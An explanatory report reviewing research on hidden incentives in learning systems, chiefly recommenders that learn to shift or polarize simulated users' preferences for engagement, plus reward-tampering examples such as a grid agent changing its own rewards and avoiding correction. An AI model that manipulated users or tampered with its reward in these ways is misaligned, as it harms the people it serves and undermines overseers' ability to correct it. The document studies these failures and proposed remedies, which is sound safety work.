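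### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

The reinforcement learning test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here there is only one player, and its opponent is its own previous action. Its rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
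| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But cooperating puts the learner in the lower row at the next step, where either action earns 1 more than in the upper row. A learner that always defects earns −1/2 per step, one that alternates averages −1/4, and one that always cooperates earns 0. If the learner discounts later rewards, always cooperating still gives the highest total discounted reward as long as the discount factor per step is above 1/2.

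A learner passes this test if it mostly defects. Cooperation counts as failure because it stands for changing the environment now to collect a reward later, as the ten-step click optimizer did with its reader.

Each learner has a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting, and it doesn't observe its previous action. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, and counted only the immediate reward. Without an outer optimizer, the learners almost never settled on cooperating.

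### What selection adds

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced to automate the tuning of settings such as the size of each training step. The method trains many learners in parallel and scores them all every *T* steps. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, it then replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to every learner's settings.

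Copying a learner copies everything it has learned, so selection acts directly on behavior. Selection can also use a different score from training. Engineers often care about a measure that gradient descent can't easily optimize, so Jaderberg and colleagues treat this flexibility as an advantage. For example, they trained translation models by gradient descent but selected among them using BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

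In both unit tests, Krueger and colleagues selected learners by their scores at the last step of each interval. Learners in large populations often failed.

The table of rewards shows why. REINFORCE compares two actions within the same row, and defecting scores 1/2 more in each row. Selection compares whole learners, which may be in different rows because of their earlier actions. A habitual cooperator is in the lower row and scores 0, while a habitual defector is in the upper row and scores −1/2. Selection therefore copies the cooperator, even though the cooperator would have scored higher on that step by defecting. In the supervised test, a learner whose second prediction has strayed above 0.5 has a first target that has stopped varying, so selection favors that learner.

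Failures were more common in larger populations and with shorter intervals. A population of 1,000 is more likely than one of 10 to include an unusual learner that cooperates most of the time. Frequent selection can then spread copies of it before REINFORCE pulls it back towards defecting.

A learner that fails these tests represents nothing about the environment it is changing. It consists of one or two numbers and takes no input, so it doesn't even have the click table's record of how far the reader has moved. But cooperators survive selection because of how their earlier actions changed the environment, so their influence is not a by-product.

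### How a one-step score can reward long-term behavior

Learners failed even when selection happened after every step (*T* = 1). A longer horizon can't explain this, since selection is then based on only one step, as REINFORCE is. Krueger and colleagues proposed that population-based training reveals the incentive in at least two ways. It can optimize over a longer time scale, and it can exploit a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it is in. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so cooperators tend to be in the better row.

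They illustrate the correlation with five learners that all cooperate, with *T* = 1 and no other training. One learner switches to defecting and earns 1/2 because it still benefits from its earlier cooperation, so selection copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the original defector has lost that benefit and earns −1/2, while its copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated. Selection then overwrites the original with the copy, which leaves two defectors. If the example continues by the same rules, both defectors then earn −1/2 while the three cooperators earn 0, and selection replaces both defectors with cooperators within a few steps.

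Krueger and colleagues ran two control experiments to separate the explanations. In the first, they replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE optimizer that maximized the total reward over the last *T* steps. Cooperation appeared only when *T* was greater than 1, so a longer time scale can reveal the incentive without population-based training. The second tested correlation by using Q-learning with no outer optimizer. These experiments show that each mechanism can work alone, but not how much each contributes when population-based training fails.

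The one-step result also applies to product tests. Suppose a company runs several feeds for a month and compares them only on clicks from the last day. The comparison still rewards a feed for how it changed its users during the previous weeks, so measuring a shorter period doesn't make the test myopic.

### Cooperation with no weight on the future

Q-learning keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The version in this control gave later rewards no weight and chose an action at random on 10% of steps. If the learner spent equal time in both rows of the table, its estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so it would defect.

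But a learner that tends to repeat itself doesn't encounter both rows equally often. Most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0, while most of its defections follow defection and earn −1/2. During a cooperative run, an occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting. Eventually the learner switches to defecting, but each further defection earns −1/2 and lowers the estimate again. In the runs that failed, the two estimates stayed close together, at about −0.07.

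In 3 of the first 5 runs that Krueger and colleagues describe, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Of all 30 runs, including those 5, 10 had learners that mostly cooperated. Some still did when the runs lasted 50,000 steps instead of 3,000.

These failures occurred only when the learners began in the cooperative state with one invented memory of a defection that had earned −1/2. Without that setup, they all learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that giving later rewards zero weight doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, but it provides little evidence about how often Q-learning would fail in practice.

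### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. *N* learners train in *N* copies of the environment, and each learner moves to a different copy at every step. If *N* is larger than *T*, the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the benefit of 1 now goes to the learner that arrives next. Because selection ranks learners against one another, cooperating lowers a learner's score and raises a competitor's. A company could try something similar by moving each user to a different test feed every day.

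Swapping reduced undesired behavior in both unit tests to nearly the level seen in learners without an outer optimizer. With swapping, no Q-learning run mostly cooperated, because a learner's state no longer depended on its own last action. Swapping was less effective for small populations with very frequent selection. Groups of 10 learners with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

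### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, one reader visits, and reader types with higher loyalty to the site visit more often. The recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the reader clicks an article according to their interests. The reader type's loyalty then changes in proportion to its interest in the top article. Its interest in that type of article always rises slightly, and its other interests fall.

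The recommender is a neural network with one layer of 100 hidden units, trained by gradient descent to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, and every learner had its own copy of the readers. They ran each trial with and without population-based training, using the same random seeds. Every ten steps, population-based training replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate ones, but it didn't tune any settings or move any readers.

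With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed earlier and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, typically collapsing to a single type after a few hundred steps.

The experiment doesn't show that real readers would respond in the same way. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift in interests into the simulation, where every recommendation increases a reader's interest in its topic. The experiment can only show whether selection strengthens that shift, much of which occurred without selection. The results also held only if reader types were about equally common at the start and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests.

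Selection also made the recommenders more accurate, and some of the additional shift could have come from better prediction alone. A more accurate recommender shows a reader the same topic more often, which narrows the reader's interests even if nothing selects for narrowing. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the shift at equal levels of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders under selection caused more shift than the others, and at low accuracy they caused less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive. But timing may explain part of the pattern, because recommenders under selection passed through the low levels of accuracy sooner, when their readers had had less time to change.

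Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, provide cleaner evidence. They reran a slightly modified version of the simulation with 100 random seeds and changed only the score used for selection. In one variant, selection scored each recommender as if its readers still had their original interests, so a recommender got no credit for having changed them. By the end of training, interests had drifted less than under ordinary selection, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Better prediction can't explain the difference, so some of the drift under ordinary selection came from rewarding recommenders for changing readers' interests. The rest had other causes, since even completely random recommendations produced some drift.

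Context swapping did not solve the problem on the news site. When Krueger and colleagues combined it with selection, it did not significantly change how fast or how far the shift went. Without selection, it mainly hampered learning. They suggest that the method doesn't suit this simulation because the copies of the site diverge, so a recommender that works well for one audience may work badly for the next.

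Farquhar and colleagues found that swapping recommenders between audiences reduced drift early in training but increased it later. Swapping slowed the recommenders' learning at first but eventually made them more accurate, and more accurate recommenders changed their readers faster. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that swapping weakens the incentive to change readers without removing it, because each recommender keeps returning to the same audiences.

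Removing the incentive is enough in the unit tests, because the learner then settles on the intended behavior, but it wouldn't have been enough on the news site, where every article changes the reader who sees it.

### From learning algorithms to language models

In *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, one of the designers of the unit tests later proposed using the prisoner's dilemma to find out whether a language model that learned only to predict text would still choose its outputs for their later effects. The post reports no results.

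The test is difficult to adapt because it is meant to assess learning algorithms, not finished models. Researchers could explain the game in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording. The post suggests that it would be simpler to train the model further on the game and reward only immediate success. If the model still cooperated, that would be fairly strong evidence, according to the post, that it was dangerous. But the model might cooperate only because it is imitating far-sighted people in its training text. A capable model might also recognize the test, because the original paper is probably in its training data.

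*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a later experiment that trained a large language model, Kimi K2.6, on a related game. The model played against copies of itself instead of its own past. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored each by its average payoff against the others. Defecting always earns more against the same opponents, so training favored it, even though a group of cooperators would have scored higher than a group of defectors. REINFORCE pushes the small learner towards defecting in the same way.

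The training also changed Kimi's answers to questions about such games. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. It became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what it causes, as the correct theory of rational choice.

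## A news recommender that learned to polarize simulated readers

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning over many steps has an incentive from the start to give up immediate reward for later reward, whereas Krueger and colleagues had to add a second optimizer before their simplest learners did so regularly. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained such a recommender on simulated news readers. It learned to show left-wing readers right-wing articles because those articles pushed them further left. They call it user tampering when a recommender changes a user's opinions, preferences or beliefs as part of a policy that increases long-term engagement.

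### From a recommendation to a later click

Suppose Alice and Bob have just joined a platform. Both have seen the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Evans and Kasirzadeh use this example to argue that a model of the problem needs a variable, *θ*, for the reader's opinions and interests, even though the recommender never observes it.

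They add *θ* to a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which things can affect which. Squares stand for decisions (here, recommendations), diamonds for rewards, and circles for everything else. Dotted arrows into a square show what information is available when the system decides. If *A*₁ is the recommendation at step 1, *S* the record of past responses and *R* the reward, the diagram contains these two paths:

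- *A*₁ → *S*₂ → *R*₁
- *A*₁ → *θ*₂ → *S*₃ → *R*₂

The upper path is the recommender's job. The recommender shows an item, the reader clicks, and the click earns a reward. Along the lower path, the item changes the reader's opinions, which affect whether the reader clicks the next item.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) gave such paths an exact meaning. A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if it can change its expected score through *X*. To test for one, imagine that the reader sees the posts the system would normally choose but has the opinions that some other post *d* would have produced. Let *U* be the normal score and *U*[*d* → *X*] the score when *d* affects only *X*. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, E(*U*[*d* → *X*]) differs from E(*U*), given what the system knows when it decides. Everitt and colleagues proved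 that a diagram permits this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the score. The proof covers a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy.

The definition leaves out side effects, such as the changes in taste that a myopic recommender causes. An arrow means only that one thing *can* affect another, so a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot establish one, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. For example, if every opinion led to the same number of clicks, the path through *θ* would give the recommender no incentive to favor one opinion over another.

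Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore call user tampering "learnable" if the recommender can influence users' opinions in some way that would raise its expected reward. They used simulation to study separately whether a particular recommender learns to do this.

### Three sources, five readers and six counters

In each episode, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one reader, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The five readers start with these click probabilities:

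| Reader | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing reader sees a right-wing item, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking left-wing items by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, averaging 1.055. Left-wing items have the mirror-image effect on right-wing readers. Evans and Kasirzadeh capped these probabilities at 0.75 because they thought a reader who clicked on everything from one side would be unrealistic. No item changes the centrist reader.

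The recommender has no access to these probabilities or to the rule that changes them. Its entire state is six counters, which record how many items from each source it has shown and how many of those the reader has clicked. The counters have just under two million possible combinations. For each combination, Q-learning estimates the total future clicks from recommending each source, discounted by only 0.1% per step. Evans and Kasirzadeh chose this table-based method over neural networks, which are more common in industry, because it provably converges to the best policy. A neural network might have settled on a harmless strategy only because it failed to find one that got more clicks.

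For a left-wing reader, the number of right-wing items shown indicates how far the reader has moved, apart from the randomness in the factor. The row number plays the same role in the ten-step news example. None of the six counters is labeled as an opinion, and none tracks whether an influence is manipulative.

### Profiling, polarizing and satisfying

After training, Evans and Kasirzadeh ran 10,000 episodes with each reader. In roughly the first quarter of each episode, the recommender showed left-wing readers centrist and left-wing items, which revealed their preferences. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing items, despite the low click rate. In the second half it mostly showed them left-wing items, which they were now more likely to click. With right-wing readers, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped.

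All six counters start at zero, so the recommender can't treat readers differently until they have responded to something. Left-wing items used for profiling will polarize a right-wing reader before the recommender has any evidence of which side the reader is on.

The centrist reader, who is immune to influence, serves as a control. The recommender recommended items roughly in proportion to the centrist's initial preferences, so it had not learned to rotate through the sources regardless of who was reading. The control is imperfect because the centrist also started with different tastes from the other readers.

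Evans and Kasirzadeh also tested the recommender on four readers not used in training. Two clicked their own side's items with probability 0.5 and everything else with probability 0.05. The other two clicked their own side's items with probability 0.35, the opposing side's with probability 0.2 and the center's with probability 0.05. The same three phases appeared. This is not very surprising, because the recommender only looks up its counters, and any combination of clicks a new reader produces could also have come from one of the five training readers.

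### Giving up clicks now for more later

This example ignores the profiling phase and uses the average factor of 1.055. Showing the strong-left reader thirty left-wing items produces 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Replacing the first with a right-wing item loses 0.3 clicks immediately but raises the probability of a click on each later left-wing item from 0.4 to 0.422. Over the remaining 29 recommendations, that adds 0.64 clicks. The swap increases total clicks as long as at least 14 recommendations follow it.

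If the recommender shows *k* right-wing items and then only left-wing ones, the expected total is about

0.1*k* + (30 − *k*) × min(0.4 × 1.055^*k*, 0.75).

| Right-wing items first | Click probability for left-wing items afterwards | Clicks on right-wing items | Clicks on left-wing items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.8 | 13.5 | 14.3 |
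| 11 | 0.72 | 1.1 | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 11.3 | 12.8 |

The best plan starts with 11 right-wing items and gets 23% more clicks than showing only left-wing items, although it is behind in clicks until the 22nd recommendation.

The real recommender gains less because it has to use some items to profile the reader. If it shows four left-wing and three centrist items for profiling, then eight right-wing items, then 15 left-wing ones, it gets about 11.9 clicks, compared with 11.1 if it had shown only left-wing items after profiling. This adds only 0.8 clicks but raises the reader's probability of clicking left-wing items from 40% to 61%.

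Evans and Kasirzadeh compared the learned policy with a simple baseline that recommends at random for the first ten steps and then always picks the source with the highest click rate so far. The baseline earned similar rewards. They conclude that the recommender heavily polarizes readers even though policies that polarize them only occasionally and by chance do about as well.

But the baseline also gets some of its clicks from polarization. On average, a third of its ten random items are right-wing, which raises the strong-left reader's probability of clicking left-wing items to about 0.48. If the baseline then settles on the left-wing source, it gets about 11.7 clicks, about 1.7 more than it would from a reader whose opinions never changed.

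In this example, the learned policy and the baseline earn nearly the same number of clicks, but the learned policy raises the reader's click probability by 21 percentage points, compared with 8 for the baseline. Clicks are therefore a poor measure of how much a policy changes readers, and an optimizer that counts only clicks does not favor the smaller change. Given enough training, table-based Q-learning will find a policy that earns only slightly more clicks, whereas a noisier method might miss a gain of 0.8 clicks.

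### Whether opposing views backfire

Evans and Kasirzadeh based their polarization rule partly on a field experiment by Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In October 2017, Bail's team surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side, though participants didn't know this when they accepted.

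Republicans assigned to the liberal account became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The estimated shift was 0.60 points for those who correctly answered every weekly question about the tweets, but only 53 people did. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant. Bail and colleagues could not identify the mechanism. They note that Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to hearing from elites, rather than to the opposing views.

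The simulation turns this into a rule that applies to every item and is the same for both sides. The rule also predicts clicks, whereas the experiment measured opinions on policy. A Republican who becomes more conservative won't necessarily click on conservative articles more often.

Later studies have mostly not found a general backfire effect. Casas and colleagues, in *Exposure to extremely partisan news from the other political side* (2022), paid liberals to read outlets such as Breitbart and conservatives to read outlets such as Mother Jones. They found little evidence that either group's attitudes moved away from the views they were reading. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) describes the field evidence as mixed and cites an experiment in which opposing content reduced hostility between parties. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025)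 describes an experiment in which Facebook users saw less from like-minded sources, but their attitudes did not become less polarized.

Bail later worked on a much larger test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which changed the feeds of thousands of American social media users for up to six months. One version added news from 95 credible and ideologically diverse outlets, and it reduced dislike of the opposing party. Adding such news is different from filling a feed with opposing partisans, but the result is hard to reconcile with a rule under which every item from the other side hardens the reader's views.

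The simulation tests whether a learner will find a way to influence readers when one exists, so the backfire rule doesn't have to be true of people. The rule is useful for this test because a recommender has to give up immediate clicks to change a reader. If left-wing articles instead made left-wing readers more left-wing, a myopic recommender would show them those articles for the immediate clicks and a long-horizon one would do the same, so it would be hard to tell the two apart.

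If each right-wing item raised the strong-left reader's click probability by less than about 2.6%, instead of 5.5%, showing one would never increase total clicks within 30 recommendations. Real readers might respond so weakly, or in so many different ways, that this strategy would not work, though some other form of influence could still increase clicks.

### What counts as exploiting a reader

Evans and Kasirzadeh distinguish learnable user tampering from tampering that a recommender exploits. The test for exploitation compares the recommender's policy with the one it would have learned from the same training if recommendations could not affect opinions. The recommender exploits user tampering if the two policies choose different items in at least one state.

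This leads to a sensible conclusion about their own recommender, although they infer it from the strategy's three phases. If opinions were fixed, there would be little reason to keep showing right-wing items to a reader already identified as left-wing from their clicks.

But the definition also flags a myopic learner that only responds to changes in its readers. The myopic news feed described earlier happened to show a reader three sensational items at random, which changed the reader's tastes, and the feed then switched to sensational news. If tastes were fixed, the same training would teach the feed to show varied news after those three items. Because the two policies differ, the feed counts as exploiting user tampering, even though training never rewarded it for changing anyone.

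Evans and Kasirzadeh's test detects tampering in a myopic feed, which conflicts with the other definition. They say that tampering has to be learnable before it can appear in a policy, but it isn't learnable for a myopic feed, because such a feed has no incentive to change its reader.

The baseline passes the test. It is a fixed rule that, given the same six counters, makes the same choice in either world. In the first ten steps, its choices are random but still the same in both worlds. The baseline polarizes readers by chance and then follows their new preferences, much as the myopic feed does.

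*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that myopic recommenders need monitoring too, but a test for exploitation should distinguish adapting to a reader who has changed from changing the reader to get more clicks. One such test would keep any changes that earlier items caused but give the recommender no credit for the change its next item causes, similar to path-specific objectives. The myopic recommender would behave the same with or without that credit, while the 30-step recommender would lose its incentive to polarize readers. Comparing each recommender with a myopic one would be simpler, but it would also flag harmless profiling, in which a recommender gives up clicks to learn about the reader.

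### Tampering with a reader or with a reward function

A system could also get more reward by altering the code or feedback that determines it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this tampering with an agent that is supposed to collect diamonds on a small grid. Its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects it. The agent can also step on tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learner makes both rewards positive and collects everything.

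One remedy is to make the agent judge every plan by its *current* reward function, so that a plan doesn't score higher for rewriting that function. In one version, the agent also plans as if the current function will govern all its later actions, which removes its reason to avoid being corrected.

This remedy would not help the news recommender. Its reward function gives one point per click, both before and after it polarizes a reader. Tampering changes the reader, and therefore which clicks occur. Under the current function, a reader who clicks on 61% of left-wing items still yields more reward than one who clicks on 40%.

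Evans and Kasirzadeh conclude that user tampering is a separate causal problem from reward-function tampering, and that promising remedies for reward-function tampering don't transfer to it. A designer could try to apply such a remedy by treating the reader's opinions as part of the reward function, since they determine what earns a reward. But the remedy only works if the reward function is private, meaning that it cannot directly affect the state of the world. A reader's opinions do affect the recommender's state, because they determine the clicks it records. They argue that no practical redesign can remove that link, since to plan ahead, the recommender needs a record of how readers responded.

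Everitt and colleagues, however, suggest that social media algorithms already tamper with their reward process if they influence users' emotions to get more likes and their intended task is to serve useful content. On this view, clicks are meant to measure usefulness, and polarizing a reader distorts that measurement. Either classification is defensible, but calling the problem reward tampering wouldn't make judging plans by the current reward function any more effective against it.

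Another of their remedies, which comes closer, has the agent use the reward function the user would have ended up with if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. A recommender built this way would score items against the opinions its reader would have had under a policy designed to have little influence. It would have to estimate those opinions, since nobody observes them.

Evans and Kasirzadeh concluded in 2021 that preventing user tampering requires a measure of success independent of observable engagement. They inferred that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable. This conclusion seems too strong. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the original reader. That would still use engagement data but remove the recommender's incentive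 to change readers' opinions, provided the model really predicted what the original reader would click.

In a later version of their paper, Evans and Kasirzadeh urge significant caution until viable safeguards exist. They also suggest combining several models and using reinforcement learning only for those that represent interests other than the user's, such as those of content creators or society at large. The model representing the user would not plan ahead, so it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions, although it could still change them by accident.

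## Short-term and long-term recommenders compared on users whose preferences drift

Evans and Kasirzadeh wrote the rule for how their simulated readers changed, but a real company doesn't know the rule for its own users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a company could learn that rule from its logs, forecast how a new recommender would change people before releasing it, and train the recommender to change them less. They also trained short-term and long-term recommenders on the same simulated users, which allows a direct comparison. The simulation builds in coauthor Stuart Russell's idea that predictable users are worth more to a recommender.

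### Users on a circle

Each user has a preference vector *u* and each item a vector *x*. Both are two-dimensional with length 1, so they are points on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is *u* · *x*, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an item pointing in the opposite direction. In a talk on the paper, Carroll and colleagues used sensationalized news and dry journalism as examples of two regions of preference space.

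At each step the recommender shows a slate, which is a mix of 36 types of item spaced 10° apart, and the user has to choose one. The choice follows a logit rule:

P(*x*) ∝ *s*(*x*) · e^(*β* *u* · *x*)

Here *s*(*x*) is the item's share of the slate, and *β* sets how consistently the user picks what they like. If a slate contains equal amounts of the perfect match and its opposite, the user is about 7 times as likely to pick the match as the opposite when *β* is 1, and about 3,000 times as likely when *β* is 4.

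Preferences then move according to a rule adapted from Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, an economic theory in which people adopt worldviews partly for the experiences they expect to have with them. The simulated user first forms an expectation of future slates by cubing the shares in the current one, which exaggerates whatever is common. If half of a slate is politics and a quarter each is sport and music, the cubes stand in the ratio 8:1:1, so the user expects 80% politics. The user then values each possible new preference *u*′ as

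*V*(*u*′) = E[*λ*(*u* · *x*) + (1 − *λ*)(*u*′ · *x*)],

where *x* is an item the user expects to consume. In the original theory of Bernheim and colleagues, *x* is whatever the *new* worldview would choose, so the current self can object to a worldview that would lead to bad choices. Carroll and colleagues set *λ* to 0.9, which gives current preferences nine tenths of the weight. Another logit rule makes users more likely to adopt preferences with a higher *V*. Their tastes drift towards what they expect to see, because liking it will make the feed more rewarding.

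### Why predictable users are worth more

In the simulation, *β* depends on a user's position on the circle, with a low peak of 1 at 80° and a high peak of 4 at 270°. Suppose two users, one at each peak, see the same even mix of content. The choice rule gives an expected engagement of about 0.45 per step for the user at 80° and 0.86 for the user at 270°, because the user at 270° picks suitable items more reliably. A recommender could therefore nearly double its reward by moving a user from the low peak to the high one.

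Users start at around 130°, which is 50° from the low peak at 80° and 140° from the high one. Their preferences drift even when the recommender shows an even mix and has no objective, because consistent choices also raise *V*. In that case they mostly drift to the low peak.

Carroll and colleagues trained both recommenders by reinforcement learning, changing only how much later engagement counted. Later engagement had no weight in myopic training and was discounted by 1% per step in long-horizon training. The long-horizon recommender earned a total engagement of 7.49 per user, against 5.71 for the myopic one, by driving users' preferences away from where they started and concentrating them in one region.

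They then scored the same choices by other preferences. Judged by users' initial preferences, the choices scored −0.08 under the long-horizon recommender and 1.99 under the myopic one. Judged by the preferences users would have formed under random recommendations, the scores were −1.09 and 2.01. The long-horizon scores are negative because an item at 270° is worth 1 to a user who has moved there, but −0.77 to the same user at 130° and −0.98 at 80°, where an even mix of recommendations would probably have left them.

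The myopic recommender also pushed users' preferences away from where they would have drifted, though much less strongly. Its choices kept only about a third of their value when judged by users' initial preferences. As with the retraining loops described earlier, the shift was a by-product, since training did not reward it.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which influencing users would increase the recommender's reward. The high peak is far from where users start, and users can't close the app, because every slate forces a choice. The experiment shows what a long-horizon optimizer does when influencing users increases reward, but not how often this condition holds on real platforms.

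A shorter horizon isn't always safer, either. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait, which earns more engagement now but makes users distrust the feed later. A myopic recommender shows clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn that it reduces engagement over time. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues also proved for a simple class of cases that if a permanent change in someone's preferences raises the average reward per step by any fixed amount, a long enough horizon makes the change worth causing, because the recommender gives up reward only once to cause it and gains at every step afterward.

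### Staying close to a trusted baseline

Engagement alone doesn't measure whether a recommender has changed its users. Carroll and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still perform well, as long as the user was engaged. They listed some changes they were willing to trust, called safe shifts, and treated large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define which changes are bad.

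One safe shift is no shift, where users keep their initial preferences *u*₀, but this is crude because people change their minds anyway. The other is the natural preference shift, which is ideally how someone's preferences would develop if they could see and digest all the available content without a recommender narrowing it down. Nobody has data on such people, so Carroll and colleagues approximated them with users who receive random recommendations. The resulting preferences are *n*ₜ.

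The distance between a user's actual preferences *u*ₜ and a safe shift is how much less the chosen items would be worth under the safe preferences. For natural shifts it is

*D* = Σ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *n*ₜ].

The training objective is total engagement minus a multiple of each distance. After collecting terms and rescaling, this is the same as maximizing

Σ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ + *ν*₁(*x*ₜ · *u*₀) + *ν*₂(*x*ₜ · *n*ₜ)].

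Carroll and colleagues set both weights to 1, so the user's current, initial and natural selves each get an equal vote on every item. That corresponds to subtracting a third of each distance from engagement. They report these totals, in which the sums use unrounded figures:

| Recommender | Engagement (current preferences) | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
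| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalized myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalized long-horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's sum from 6.33 to 16.05. Since the recommender was trained on this sum, the increase mainly shows that the optimizer worked. The better evidence is that users' simulated preferences visibly stayed closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a company might disagree, because engagement fell by almost 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and ended up lower than the unpenalized myopic recommender's.

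With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored better than the myopic one when measured against both baselines, because planning helped it keep users' preferences close to them. When the objective counted only engagement, planning had moved those preferences away.

Unlike an ordinary distance, this one can be negative. It is negative for the penalized long-horizon recommender, whose users chose items that suited their initial preferences slightly better than their current ones. The distance also doesn't reflect preference changes that leave the value of the chosen items the same. If a user's actual preference lies 40° to one side of a chosen item and the natural preference 40° to the other, the two preferences are 80° apart but the measured distance is zero.

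### A penalty with no concept of manipulation

The ten-step news feed from the start of the report, where each sensational item made the reader likelier to click the next, shows what the penalized objective contains. Using click probabilities as values, and a random feed that shows each kind of news half the time, the totals are:

| Judged by | Ten sensational items | Ten varied items |
|---|---|---|
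| The reader's current preferences | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Initial preferences | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Sum | 14.7 | 15.0 |

An optimizer that counts only clicks chooses sensational news, and one that maximizes the sum chooses varied news. But maximizing the sum would also stop the mathematics tutor with the same click table, as the cruder penalty did. The penalty measures how far people have moved from a baseline that somebody decided to trust. It has no term for deception, exploiting a weakness or bypassing someone's judgment, so a reader who was worn down and a pupil who learned something can incur the same penalty.

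Carroll and colleagues call the approach risk-averse. They expect and accept that it will penalize some harmless recommenders, because no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete.

It is unusually clear what the recommenders in this experiment represented, because the engineers gave them running estimates of each user's initial, current and natural preferences as inputs to speed up training. The unpenalized long-horizon recommender therefore had the information needed to calculate how far it had shifted users' preferences from where they would otherwise have been, and it still shifted them. The penalized version had the same information but a different objective, and neither version had a variable for manipulation.

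The baseline can also fail in the other direction, by permitting influence that people would regret. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Derek, adapting a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life if he tried it. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and doesn't act on it. An assistant that scores its actions by those natural preferences will encourage him to become a poet, and so push him into preferences he would never have formed without it. (Which of Derek's preferences ought to count is a separate question.)

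### Forecasting the shift from logged choices

The penalty relies on preferences that no company can observe, so Carroll and colleagues had to infer them from logs of what users saw and chose. A neural network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The assumed choice rule combines that distribution with the next slate to predict what the user will choose. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the logged choices, so the inferred preferences, and the changes in them, are the ones that best explain the users' behavior.

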